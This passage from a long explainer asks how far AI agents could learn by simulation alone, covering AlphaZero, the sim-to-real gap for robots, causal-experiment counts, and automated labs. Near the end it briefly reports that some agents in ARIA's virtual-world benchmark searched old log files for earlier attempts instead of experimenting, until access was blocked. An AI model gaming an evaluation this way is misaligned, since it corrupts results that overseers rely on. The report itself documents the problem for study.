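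One of his examples is ammonia, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom above three hydrogens. The nitrogen passes through to the other side about 30 billion times a second. In its lowest-energy state, the molecule is an equal mixture of both pyramids, so it has no preferred side. The same equations allow a mixture of left-handed and right-handed forms of a sugar. But a sugar molecule is too large to turn inside out in any realistic time, so it keeps the form in which it was made. A theorist who calculated only the lowest-energy state would miss this handedness, which matters so much in biology.

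Superconductivity shows how hard such concepts can be to find. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered it by experiment in 1911. Physicists had the necessary quantum mechanics by the late 1920s but no satisfactory explanation until 1957, even though they knew what they were trying to explain. Once they had the right concept, progress was quick. In 1962 Brian Josephson predicted from theory that a current could flow between two superconductors through a thin insulator without a voltage, and experimenters confirmed this within about a year. Anderson's argument is therefore about how hard the concepts are to find, and it doesn't prove that an agent much better than people at finding them would also need decades, or an experiment to reveal the phenomenon.

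### Computational irreducibility

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram makes the stronger claim that the only general way to find out what many systems will do is to follow their rules step by step. He calls this computational irreducibility.

Simple cellular automata, such as rows of cells that are each black or white, show the difference a shortcut makes. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black at the previous step. Starting from a single black cell, the pattern soon looks complicated, but its black cells match the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle. This makes it easy to work out that after 1,048,576 steps only two cells will be black, one at each end of the pattern. Rule 30 is almost as simple, but a cell's own colour also matters, and the pattern looks largely random. Rule 30 is Wolfram's usual example of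 irreducibility.

If cells were irreducible in every respect, an agent would need something like the 600,000-year calculation. But Wolfram also argues that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that an observer can predict without following every step. He describes scientific progress as the discovery of more of these pockets, and suggests that bigger brains might be able to use more of them at once. Whole-cell models support this view. They take only days to reproduce the timing of a cell's division because they ignore almost everything its atoms do. However, the feature an agent wants to predict may not be in one of these pockets.

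### Finding shortcuts without measurements

An agent could find some shortcuts by simulation alone. It could run a detailed model of a small part of the cell, try simpler descriptions, and keep the ones that give the same results. For a protein that spends most of its time waiting to fold, the agent could run thousands of short simulations in parallel and combine their statistics, which partly avoids having to compute every step in order.

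An agent might even train its own version of AlphaFold on simulated proteins. Anton 3 can simulate a small protein in water for about 200 microseconds per day, so a millisecond takes five days. At that rate, simulating 170,000 proteins for a millisecond each would take one machine about 2,300 years, or a thousand machines a little over two years. A large organisation could do this, but the simulations would cover only small proteins that fold quickly, and every error in the force field would end up in the training data.

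Shortcuts that work in a small test can also fail inside a cell. A standard formula for the diffusion coefficient of a ball of radius r in a liquid is

D = k_B T / (6πηr),

where T is the temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and η is the liquid's viscosity. It works well for many proteins in water. Green fluorescent protein, which biologists use as a glowing marker, has a diffusion coefficient of about 87 square micrometres per second in water. In *E. coli* it is only about 8, because the interior is so crowded. An agent that knew about the crowding could simulate it, but it would first need to know roughly what was in the cell.

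Calculated reaction rates are a bigger problem. Even at chemical accuracy, they can be off by a factor of five, and a cell has hundreds of reactions that must stay in balance. Some of the 2022 model's cells stopped growing even though most of its rates came from experiments. An agent could rule out any combination of rates that produces a dead cell, since it knows the real cell lives, but many wrong combinations would probably remain. The agent would also have to work out what each protein does. When Stevens and colleagues built their model, biologists still did not know what 91 of the minimal cell's genes did.

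Measurements of the whole system can replace many measurements of its parts. In *Bridging the Gap*, Geyer, Mol and colleagues (2010) studied the photosynthetic machinery of a purple bacterium, where about two thirds of the reaction parameters were unknown. They adjusted a simulation until it matched experiments that recorded how the system changed over time. The resulting model was consistent, and its values for the parameters that other researchers had already measured were in the expected range.

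## When does learning inside a simulation work in the real world?

An agent can use a simulation to practise as well as to predict. It tries actions, sees the results and improves, without the expense or danger of practising in the real world. This has worked best in board games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from their rules alone.

### How AlphaZero taught itself chess

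Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learned. A neural network takes a board position and gives a probability p for each move, along with a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. At first its weights are random, so its output is useless. To choose a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to promising positions, and that it has not yet explored much. The share of the search spent on each move gives a better set of probabilities, π. AlphaZero plays both sides until the game ends with a result z, and then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

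(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second pulls the network's initial move probabilities for a position towards those produced by the search, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the games. The network trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions. Chess has around 10⁴⁷ positions, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), so AlphaZero trained on almost none of them. After four hours of training, it was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the other 72. It also beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with two draws. Some chess programmers objected that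 Stockfish had too little memory and a fixed minute for every move. DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game match against Stockfish under more normal conditions in 2018. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network had learned which ones were worth examining. It also discovered the 12 most popular human openings on its own.

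AlphaZero is the clearest known case of re-derivation. DeepMind trained it without any of the chess knowledge that players had built up over centuries. For example, the rules give a rook no value, but players learned from experience that it is worth about five pawns. All such knowledge follows from the rules, so AlphaZero faced only logical uncertainty. Its simulator also could not misrepresent chess, because a game played inside a computer is a real game of chess. People designed the network and the search, but put no chess strategy into them. AlphaZero could not have worked out contingent facts about chess, such as that the Ruy López opening is named after a 16th-century Spanish priest.

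### Is physics like chess?

In November 2023, Isaac King argued in a comment on journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI that the real world is like chess because both follow fairly simple rules, which for the world are the laws of physics. He acknowledged that the world has vastly more possible "moves", but said that chess already has too many to search exhaustively, and that chess programs succeed by ignoring most of them. He concluded that an AI could simulate the world and train on the results.

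Lee's main objection in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* (Understanding AI, late December 2023) is that a realistic simulator has to be built from data about the world, so simulation can't replace collecting that data.

King called the rules of physics deterministic. That is doubtful in quantum mechanics, but chance alone would not make the method fail. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned backgammon, a game with dice, by playing itself, and came close to the best human players.

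The time needed to simulate each move is a bigger problem. AlphaZero's network reduces the number of futures the search has to consider, but it doesn't make each one faster to calculate. In chess this hardly matters, because a computer can update the board in far less than a thousandth of a second. In physics, predicting the result of a single action may take a long simulation. Even at one second per simulation, running one for each of the 2.9 billion positions AlphaZero trained on would take one computer about 91 years, and its searches examined many more positions than that. Simulating every atom in a small bacterium through one cell division would take hundreds of thousands of years.

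Every game of chess also starts from the same known position. Lee points out that someone who runs a company or negotiates a contract depends on facts about other people that nobody can deduce from first principles. King answered a similar point by citing games that hide information, such as StarCraft, a war video game in which players can't see most of what their opponents do. DeepMind's program AlphaStar played it better than almost all humans. But AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games, and StarCraft's rules at least specify everything an opponent could be hiding.

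Lee's premise that simulators need data holds up better. A rocket has far too many atoms to simulate individually, so engineers must decide what to leave out, and to decide well they need to know how rockets fail. Fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course, but a simulation will show this only if someone included the sloshing. Engineers do build new skyscrapers without first watching prototypes collapse, as one commenter objected, but they rely on measurements of steel, concrete and wind, and on experience with earlier buildings. Even then they can miss something. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in 2000, it swayed sideways under the crowd, and people adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse. The engineers' calculations had not included this effect, and the bridge closed after two days.

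The two sides later moved closer together. In a later comment on Understanding AI, the commenter, apparently King, accepts that even a superintelligence would need outside data for its simulations, but expects it to get much more out of that data than human engineers do.

### Waymo since 2023

Lee's main example was Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Lee accepted that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, but didn't think their driving was superhuman. The cars had trouble with unusual traffic and with directions from police officers, and they did not yet carry passengers on freeways.

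The evidence on crashes is now much stronger. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded safety institute IIHS, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police. Waymo's own analysis of 271 million miles up to June 2026 found 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026).

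Freeways have proved harder. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025 (CBS News, *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix*). It paused them the following May to improve how its cars handle construction zones and flooded roads (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*, 2026). It later resumed them, but California barred the cars from freeways in November 2026 (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Three of the cars had driven into a construction zone, and another had tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Lee had used a police officer directing traffic as an example of something hard to simulate, because a simulator would have to predict what the officer will do.

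So Lee underestimated how well the cars would drive, but was largely right about where they would struggle. The safety record also doesn't show what simulation can achieve alone, since Waymo has used a great deal of real driving to improve both its software and its simulator. Waymo (2026) describes a new simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on an enormous collection of videos to generate interactive scenes. It can put a tornado or an elephant on the road, including in situations that Waymo's cars have never met. This weakens Lee's argument slightly, because some of the data can come from outside the task. However, an elephant that looks realistic may not move as a real one would.

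### The gap between simulation and reality

Skills learned in a simulator often work less well in the real world, a loss that roboticists call the reality gap or sim-to-real gap. A robot's policy, the rule that turns what it senses into actions, may depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. If a simulated object's surface is slightly too rough, for instance, the robot may learn a grip that slips on the real object.

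The simulator may give little sign of such a problem. *SimRetract* (2026) trained a robot in simulation to take over a retractor, an instrument that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand. With a mask marking the instrument in the camera image, the robot grasped it in 94% of simulated trials and 90% of 50 real ones. Without the mask, the success rate fell to 88% in simulation and 22% on the real robot. An agent that saw only the simulated results would have concluded that the mask mattered little.

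The most common remedy is domain randomization, which trains a policy in many different versions of the simulator. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomization, which varies things like lighting and textures, from dynamics randomization, which varies physical properties such as mass and friction. Suppose ξ stands for all these settings and R(π, ξ) is the reward that a policy π earns under them. (This π is unrelated to AlphaZero's probabilities.) Instead of choosing the policy that does best for a single guess at ξ, the developer chooses the one that maximises

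J(π) = average of R(π, ξ) over many random choices of ξ.

The resulting policy may work under a wide range of conditions. If it has memory, it may instead learn to infer the conditions from how things respond to its actions. For example, a robot hand that detects an object slipping can tighten its grip even if no one has measured the friction.

Someone still has to choose what to vary and by how much. Trying a thousand values for friction won't help if the real problem is a flexible cable that the simulator leaves out. Very wide ranges also cause problems. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites a theoretical upper limit on the gap that grows as N³ log N, where N is the number of candidate simulators, so doubling N makes the limit more than eight times larger. It attributes this partly to uniform randomization ignoring existing data from the real system, and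 studies a method that uses such data to concentrate on plausible simulators.

Simulated scores also can't show whether the randomization has helped. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), policies trained with and without it performed about equally well in the simulator. The researchers used real-world success rates to judge whether varying the motors' response helped, and found no clear benefit.

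### Robots trained in simulation

In a well-known early success, OpenAI trained a neural network entirely in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). Over about 13,000 years of simulated experience, an algorithm widened the range of conditions as the network improved. The real hand succeeded on the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time. A standard algorithm, not the neural network, worked out which faces to turn, and the team got its best results using a cube with built-in sensors.

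Turning objects in the fingers is still difficult. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) reports a large gap between simulation and reality even after the researchers measured their hardware's properties and used randomization. Their best policy turned a cube to the desired position twice on average before dropping it. *DexSim2Real* (2026) compared three kinds of randomization on a similar task. Ordinary randomization succeeded 65% of the time in simulation and 32% in reality. An automatic method scored 64% and 43%. The researchers' own method, which uses feedback from a large pretrained model on how realistic the simulated images look, reached 81% and 71%.

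Learning in simulation can transfer much better to the real world when training also includes some real data. In *DEXTERA* (2026), policies trained only on simulated examples succeeded in an average of 29% of real-world attempts. Adding real examples raised the average to 62%.

Ace, a table tennis robot, provides evidence for both King and Lee. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* says that its control system learned entirely in simulation. In April 2025, Ace beat some elite players but no professionals. By April 2026, it had beaten seven ranked professionals, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). Practice in a simulator can therefore produce a physical skill that very few people have.

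But the simulator contained a lot of information from real games. The simulated rallies started from moments in recorded human play. To reach professional level, Sony AI added shots from Ace's matches to the training. It also used match data to improve its models of how the ball flies, bounces off the table and leaves the racket. The team had to test Ace's simulated serves on the real robot and discard those that failed. Fewer failed once the simulation varied the ball toss.

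### Can a simulation produce new knowledge?

A commenter on Understanding AI, apparently Lee, claims that in most fields synthetic data can only summarise what is already in the training set, and that new knowledge requires contact with the world. Philosophers of science have debated a similar question about simulations.

Claus Beisbart, in *How Can Computer Simulations Produce New Knowledge?* (2012), treats a simulation as an argument, with the equations and starting state as premises and the result as the conclusion. The premises already imply the conclusion, but the scientist still learns something by working it out. AlphaZero produced new knowledge in this sense, as does anyone who proves a theorem. Simulation can resolve an agent's logical uncertainty, but not its uncertainty about whether the premises are true.

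Paul Humphreys, in *Extending Ourselves* (2004), emphasises that no person can follow every step of a large simulation, which he calls epistemic opacity. Scientists therefore often have to trust a result without being able to trace the argument for it. A more capable agent might follow more of the steps, but it would still have to do the computation.

Eric Winsberg doubts that simulations are usually straightforward deductions from theory. One of his examples, in *Science in the Age of Computer Simulation* (2010), is artificial viscosity. A shock wave in air is much thinner than the cells of a typical simulation grid, so programmers knowingly make the simulated air near the shock far more viscous than real air, which spreads the wave over several cells. They trust this trick mainly because it has worked before, including in comparisons with experiments. The invented force that separated chromosomes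 in the simulated bacterium was a similar fix with a much shorter track record.

Wendy Parker argues in *Does Matter Really Matter?* (2009) that running a simulation is an experiment on a computer, and that scientists learn most directly about how the programmed computer behaves. To draw conclusions about another system, they need reasons to think that the computer and that system are alike in the relevant ways. The two don't have to be made of the same material. For example, a good computer model is a better guide to tomorrow's weather than a tank of real air and water.

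These views are more compatible than they may seem. Beisbart explains how an agent can learn from a simulation if it has reason to accept the simulation's premises. Winsberg and Parker show that much of that reason usually comes from outside the simulation. Chess is unusual because people invented its rules, so the rules can't misdescribe anything outside the game.

### Four questions to ask about a simulation

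To judge whether an agent could learn something by simulation alone, a reader can ask whether the agent knows the rules, whether it knows the starting state, whether it can afford the run, and whether it could notice errors from inside. Rough answers for some of the cases above are:

| Case | Rules known? | Starting state known? | Run affordable? | Errors noticeable from inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
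| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colour of glowing hydrogen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Robot hand turning a cube | Roughly | Roughly | Yes | Often not |
| Driving among people | Only in part | Only in part | Yes, if simplified | Often not |
| Every atom of a dividing cell | Nearly | No | No | Only in part |

An agent that doesn't know the starting state can sometimes still succeed by simulating many possible ones and looking for a plan that works in most of them, as domain randomization does. If the full simulation takes too much compute, the agent may find a simpler model that gives the same answer.

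Errors that the agent can't notice are more dangerous, because it has no reason to look for a remedy. The agent can repeat a simulation with smaller time steps, check that energy is conserved, or compare two methods. These checks catch many mistakes in the calculation, but they are much less useful when the simulator leaves something out. The engineers of the Millennium Bridge would not have discovered its problem by using smaller time steps, because their model did not include walkers who react to the swaying.

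## Which questions need experiments, and how few are enough?

The engineers who repaired the Millennium Bridge first made it sway again by asking gradually larger groups of people to walk along it. It stayed nearly still until there were about 160 of them. The opening day had already shown that a crowd could make the bridge sway, but the size of the crowd, its pace and the wind had all varied together. In an experiment, the experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest as constant as possible.

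Measuring a weak force can take a lot of work. In 1797 and 1798, Henry Cavendish measured the gravity between lead balls. He hung a 1.8-metre rod horizontally from a wire, with a 0.73-kilogram ball at each end. He then placed a 158-kilogram ball near each small one. The Earth pulled on the small balls about 50 million times as hard as the large balls did, but it pulled straight down, so it could not turn the rod. The large balls pulled sideways and turned the rod by 0.16 degrees at most, until the twisted wire pushed back equally hard. Cavendish then moved the large balls to the other side of the small ones. This reversed their pull and changed nothing else, so the change in the rod's position had to come from the large balls. He kept the apparatus in a closed box and read it through telescopes from outside the shed, to avoid stirring or warming the air. titotal cited this measurement in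 the dispute about the falling apple and remarked that nobody could do such an experiment by accident.

The experiment also separated explanations that fitted all the evidence from falling objects and orbits. An apple falls with an acceleration of

g = GM / R²,

where M is the Earth's mass, R is its radius and G is the strength of gravity. Anyone who knows g and R can calculate the product GM, and the Moon's orbit gives the same product. But a heavy Earth with weak gravity and a light Earth with strong gravity would produce exactly the same falling apples and the same orbit, so better observations of either would not have helped. Cavendish could tell these cases apart because he knew the mass of his lead balls. He found that the Earth is 5.448 times as dense as water, about 1% below the modern value. In 1774 another team had used the pull of a Scottish mountain instead, but they had to estimate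 the mountain's mass, and their result was nearly 20% too low.

### Causes that observation cannot separate

Suppose two genes, A and B, tend to be active at the same time. A may switch on B, B may switch on A, or a third gene may switch on both. A scientist who only observes the genes may see the same pattern in each case. If the scientist instead sets A's activity at random, nothing else controls A. If B still varies with A, then A influences B. If it doesn't, either B influences A or neither influences the other.

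Statisticians draw such relations as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Observation alone reveals some of the arrows. For example, if A and C each influence B but have no other connection, they are unrelated overall but related among cases where B has the same value. No other graph of these three genes produces that pattern. But if A influences B and B influences C, then A and C are related overall and unrelated among cases where B has the same value. The same is true if both arrows are reversed, or if B influences both A and C, so no amount of observation can distinguish these three graphs.

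*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) shows that if each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case necessary, to find every causal arrow among N variables. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, the number falls to log₂(N) + 1, rounded down.

For 16 variables, that means 5 experiments instead of 15. Each variable gets a number from 0 to 15, written with four binary digits, so that 5 becomes 0101. The first experiment randomises the eight variables whose first digit is 1, the second randomises those whose second digit is 1, and so on for the third and fourth digits. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them and only observes the other. This shows whether the randomised variable directly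 influences the other.

You randomise variable 15 (1111 in binary) in each of the first four experiments, so you can't see whether any other variable influences it. In the fifth experiment, you therefore randomise nothing and observe which pairs of variables are directly connected. If variable 15 is directly connected to another variable but doesn't influence it, that other variable must influence variable 15. If you could randomise at most four variables at a time, you would need seven experiments for these 16 variables. For 1,000 variables, you would need 999 experiments if you randomised one variable at a time, and 10 if you could randomise any number at once.

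These figures are for an agent with no prior knowledge of the answer, and in the worst case even a perfect reasoner without that knowledge could not do better. Eberhardt and colleagues point out that prior knowledge can reduce the figures. An agent that knows sunlight affects plants and plants don't affect the Sun has one fewer arrow to test.

The theorem also assumes that no unmeasured factor influences two of the variables, that the sample is unbiased, that there are no feedback loops, and that the scientist has enough data to know exactly which variables are related. One "experiment" may therefore involve thousands of measurements. Living cells are full of feedback loops, so they violate at least one of these assumptions. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that when there may be unmeasured common causes, N experiments on single variables, or 2 log₂(N) on many at once, are always enough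 for N variables. For 16 variables, that would be 16 single-variable experiments or 8 experiments on many at once.

### Can thinking replace slow experiments?

In his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argues that thinking cannot replace experiments. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was responding to a scenario in which a new superintelligence solves protein folding within hours, emails orders for custom proteins to several laboratories, and has working nanotechnology days later. Kelly answers that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading the literature and thinking, because the literature doesn't contain the necessary data. An AI could simulate a cell much faster than a real one lives, but someone would still have to check the simulation against real cells, which can't be hurried.

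AlphaFold has since done part of what the scenario described, but it relied on decades of measurements, which supports Kelly's point. Kelly overstates this point when he says that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider. Theorists have often found new consequences of known laws, as Josephson did when he predicted a current between superconductors.

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), takes a middle position. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve:

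- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, ethics and people's habits restrict what anyone can do.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

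Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces one on animals. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. As evidence, he says that the same few people often make them and that many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

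Better thinking could have removed some of that delay. In 2005, biologists inferred that CRISPR defends bacteria against viruses by comparing DNA sequences, many of them already in public databases. But they needed several more years of experiments to confirm this and to learn how the system cuts DNA. Amodei's figure of ten is a guess that this history only partly supports.

### Choosing the next experiment

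A better reasoner may also need fewer experiments because it chooses them better. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) expresses the choice as a formula. The best next experiment is the one, a, that maximises

E[U(y, a)] + η I(ω; Y_a | D) − λ Cost(a) − κ Risk(a).

The first term is the average value of the result y, such as a better battery, for its own sake. I is the average number of bits the result should reveal about the unknown truth ω, given the data D so far. The weights η, λ and κ reflect how much the experimenter cares about information, cost and risk.

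The information term limits how much choosing tests well can reduce the number needed. A yes-or-no test gives at most one bit, so finding the one good candidate among 1,000 takes at least about ten tests on average. Testing candidates one at a time would take about 500, so choosing well can still avoid most of those tests if the experimenter can test many candidates together.

An experiment that reveals the meaning of one triplet in the genetic code has 21 possible results, so it gives at most 4.4 bits of information. Someone who thought every possible table equally likely would need 64 of these experiments to get all 281 bits. But someone who could sequence a gene and its protein would learn dozens of triplets at once. A better instrument can save more experiments than a better choice of experiment, which fits Amodei's emphasis on tools.

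### What automated laboratories have achieved

In a self-driving lab, an algorithm chooses experiments based on earlier results and machines carry them out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang et al., 2025) collected 33 estimates of how many experiments such algorithms save. The savings ranged from 1.3-fold to 100-fold, with a median of sixfold, and tended to be larger when there were more things to vary. An experimenter who picks recipes at random needs 69 tries for an even chance of finding one in the best 1%, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about one half. A sixfold saving would reduce this to about 12.

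The real advantage over scientists is probably smaller. Most of the estimates compare the algorithm with random choice, and only seven come from new physical experiments rather than existing data or computer models. In one study, 50 expert chemists and an algorithm each tried to improve the yield of a reaction, using a collection of existing results. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the algorithm's average was ahead by the 15th. Within 50 experiments, the algorithm found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. The chemists' early lead suggests background knowledge matters most when there are few results to learn from.

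A language model can bring such knowledge to an automated lab. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a Ginkgo Bioworks laboratory to lower the cost of making protein with the contents of broken-up cells. GPT-5 designed the first recipes from what it already knew and revised them after each round of results. After six rounds in six months, the best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record.

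People also contributed to this improvement. After the third round, they improved the DNA and the cell extract, then gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. But GPT-5 had suggested several ingredients critical to the record before it had that paper. The project used 29,527 recipes, so it is better evidence of how many experiments an AI can run than of how few it needs. Some of the designs were impossible. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that GPT-5 once tried to include so many ingredients that the recipe required a negative amount of water.

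A chemistry project in October 2026 needed far fewer experiments. Google's Gemini 4 and Molecule.one's AI platform, Maria, looked for a new way to join two common building blocks of molecules. They produced an idea and a detailed plan within three days, according to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*. Maria then worked out 384 experiments. This took 30 minutes, and running them and analysing the results took six days, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*.

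Almost all of the first-round experiments failed because nearly every one contained two ingredients that react badly together. Neither the chemists nor the AI had foreseen this, though a few trial reactions might have revealed it. One experiment that didn't combine the two ingredients worked. After the chemists found the cause, the second round succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts and the third in 6 of 7. The three rounds totaled 487 automated experiments, plus some checks by hand.

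R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* reports that an earlier project with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Maria used 10,080 reactions to raise the average yield of a different reaction from 16.6% to 25.2%. People approved the experiments and corrected some procedures. When chemists repeated 14 of the reactions by hand, 11 gave higher yields with the new method.

### What a trial costs in different subjects

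An agent can recover missing knowledge more easily when trials take little time and money. Trials take the least in mathematics and software, where the agent can run them on a computer. If each test takes a second, an agent can run more than 30 million in a year, one after another, and use each result to choose the next test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that AI models had done original security research in its tests. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists physics and mathematics as fields where people can often evaluate ideas without touching the physical world. This is true of many calculations in physics, but not of Amodei's example of particle physics.

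Chemistry requires materials and equipment, which other people may notice. But individual reactions can be cheap, because robots can run thousands of them in tiny volumes. Molecule.one's *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025) gives a rate of 12,000 reactions a week. Other automated labs are less reliable. In a test of AutoLabs, which turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a robot, the robot could fully carry out only two of five experiments, according to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*.

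Biology is usually slower because cells and animals need time to grow. Amodei says experiments on cells can take days or weeks, and those on animals can take months. Running more of them in parallel doesn't help when each round depends on the one before. In the GPT-5 project, each reaction took about 20 hours, so six rounds required only five days of waiting. Other work took up most of the six months, and better automation could speed it up. But if each round were a three-month study of mice, six rounds would take 18 months even if the other work took no time.

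AI systems can also generate hypotheses faster than anyone can test them. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes a Swedish system that generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, involving 16 amino acids. The researchers chose hypotheses about five of those amino acids to test.

Medicine has the slowest trials, since a study in people can take years, or decades if it measures long-term effects. Some informative experiments would also be unethical. Researchers couldn't randomly assign people to smoke for 30 years, for example, so they established that smoking causes lung cancer from other evidence.

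A quicker measurement can sometimes replace a slow one, but it can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with these heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo, more than twice as many died on two of the drugs as on the placebo. The researchers stopped giving those two drugs in 1989.

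## What have machines worked out that was missing from their training data?

Once an agent has measurements, it still has to find the law behind them. Programs have done this in simple cases since the late 1970s, when Pat Langley's BACON recovered Kepler's third law from a table of numbers. The law is

T² = a³,

where T is the time a planet takes to go round the Sun, in years, and a is its average distance from the Sun, as a multiple of the Earth's. For Mars, a is 1.524 and T is 1.881, so both sides equal about 3.54. BACON multiplied and divided the columns of its table until it found a combination with the same value in every row.

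Newer programs use symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data. In 2009 a program at Cornell University learned Newton's second law and the conservation of momentum from a swinging pendulum, according to BBC Science Focus' *Would a modern computer be able to derive the equation E=mc2?* Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything?* describes a larger test, in which Max Tegmark and Silviu-Marian Udrescu generated data from 100 equations in a physics textbook and their program recovered all 100. The program had not been given the textbook, so it could not have copied the answers. But the data for each equation already included every quantity in it, and working out which quantities matter is a large part of a discovery.

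### Inventing mass and energy

The program in *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) had to construct most of those quantities itself. It was given 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes. The data for each experiment included only the objects, their arrangement, a few settings and the objects' positions over time, with random errors added. The program could combine these numbers using algebra and differentiation.

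The program defined velocity as the rate at which position changes. To define mass, it hung each ball from the same spring and recorded how far the spring stretched. It could also define mass by how quickly a ball oscillated on a spring, and it found that the two definitions agree. Physicists call the two quantities gravitational and inertial mass, and their equality was one of Einstein's starting points for general relativity.

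When a law failed in a new experiment, the program tried to repair it with a simple extra term. In collisions between balls, for example, the total of mv² (mass times velocity squared) stays the same. This is no longer true when a spring is involved, so the program added a term for the spring:

Σ mv² + Σ k(ΔL)² = constant,

where k is the spring's stiffness and ΔL is how far it has stretched or shrunk. Apart from a factor of two, this is the conservation of energy. In runs of up to 1,200 attempts, the program found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average, including Newton's second law. It still found the important laws when Fang and colleagues removed some experiments at random.

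However, the simulated world suited this kind of search. Its only forces were gravity and the pull of springs, so friction didn't obscure the laws, and the program started with each object already identified as a ball or a spring.

Language models need a different test because their training data already covers Newton's laws. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes five virtual worlds, each with about five invented rules unlike those on Earth. Agents built on language models could experiment with simulated instruments for up to 24 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither model found more than three of the five.

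These scores are generous, since ARIA used the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong rules. Both models are weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. ARIA kept the rules secret to keep them out of future training data. It also had to block access to old log files, because in early runs some agents searched them for previous attempts instead of relying on new experiments.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

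A neural network can predict well without finding the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems it had not seen.

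Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned about gravity. They trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Next they trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula that described its predictions. The regression found a different formula for each of five samples, rather than Newton's law of gravity, F ∝ m₁m₂ / r². One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on the distance r. The same regression recovered Newton's law from a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the method did not cause the failure.

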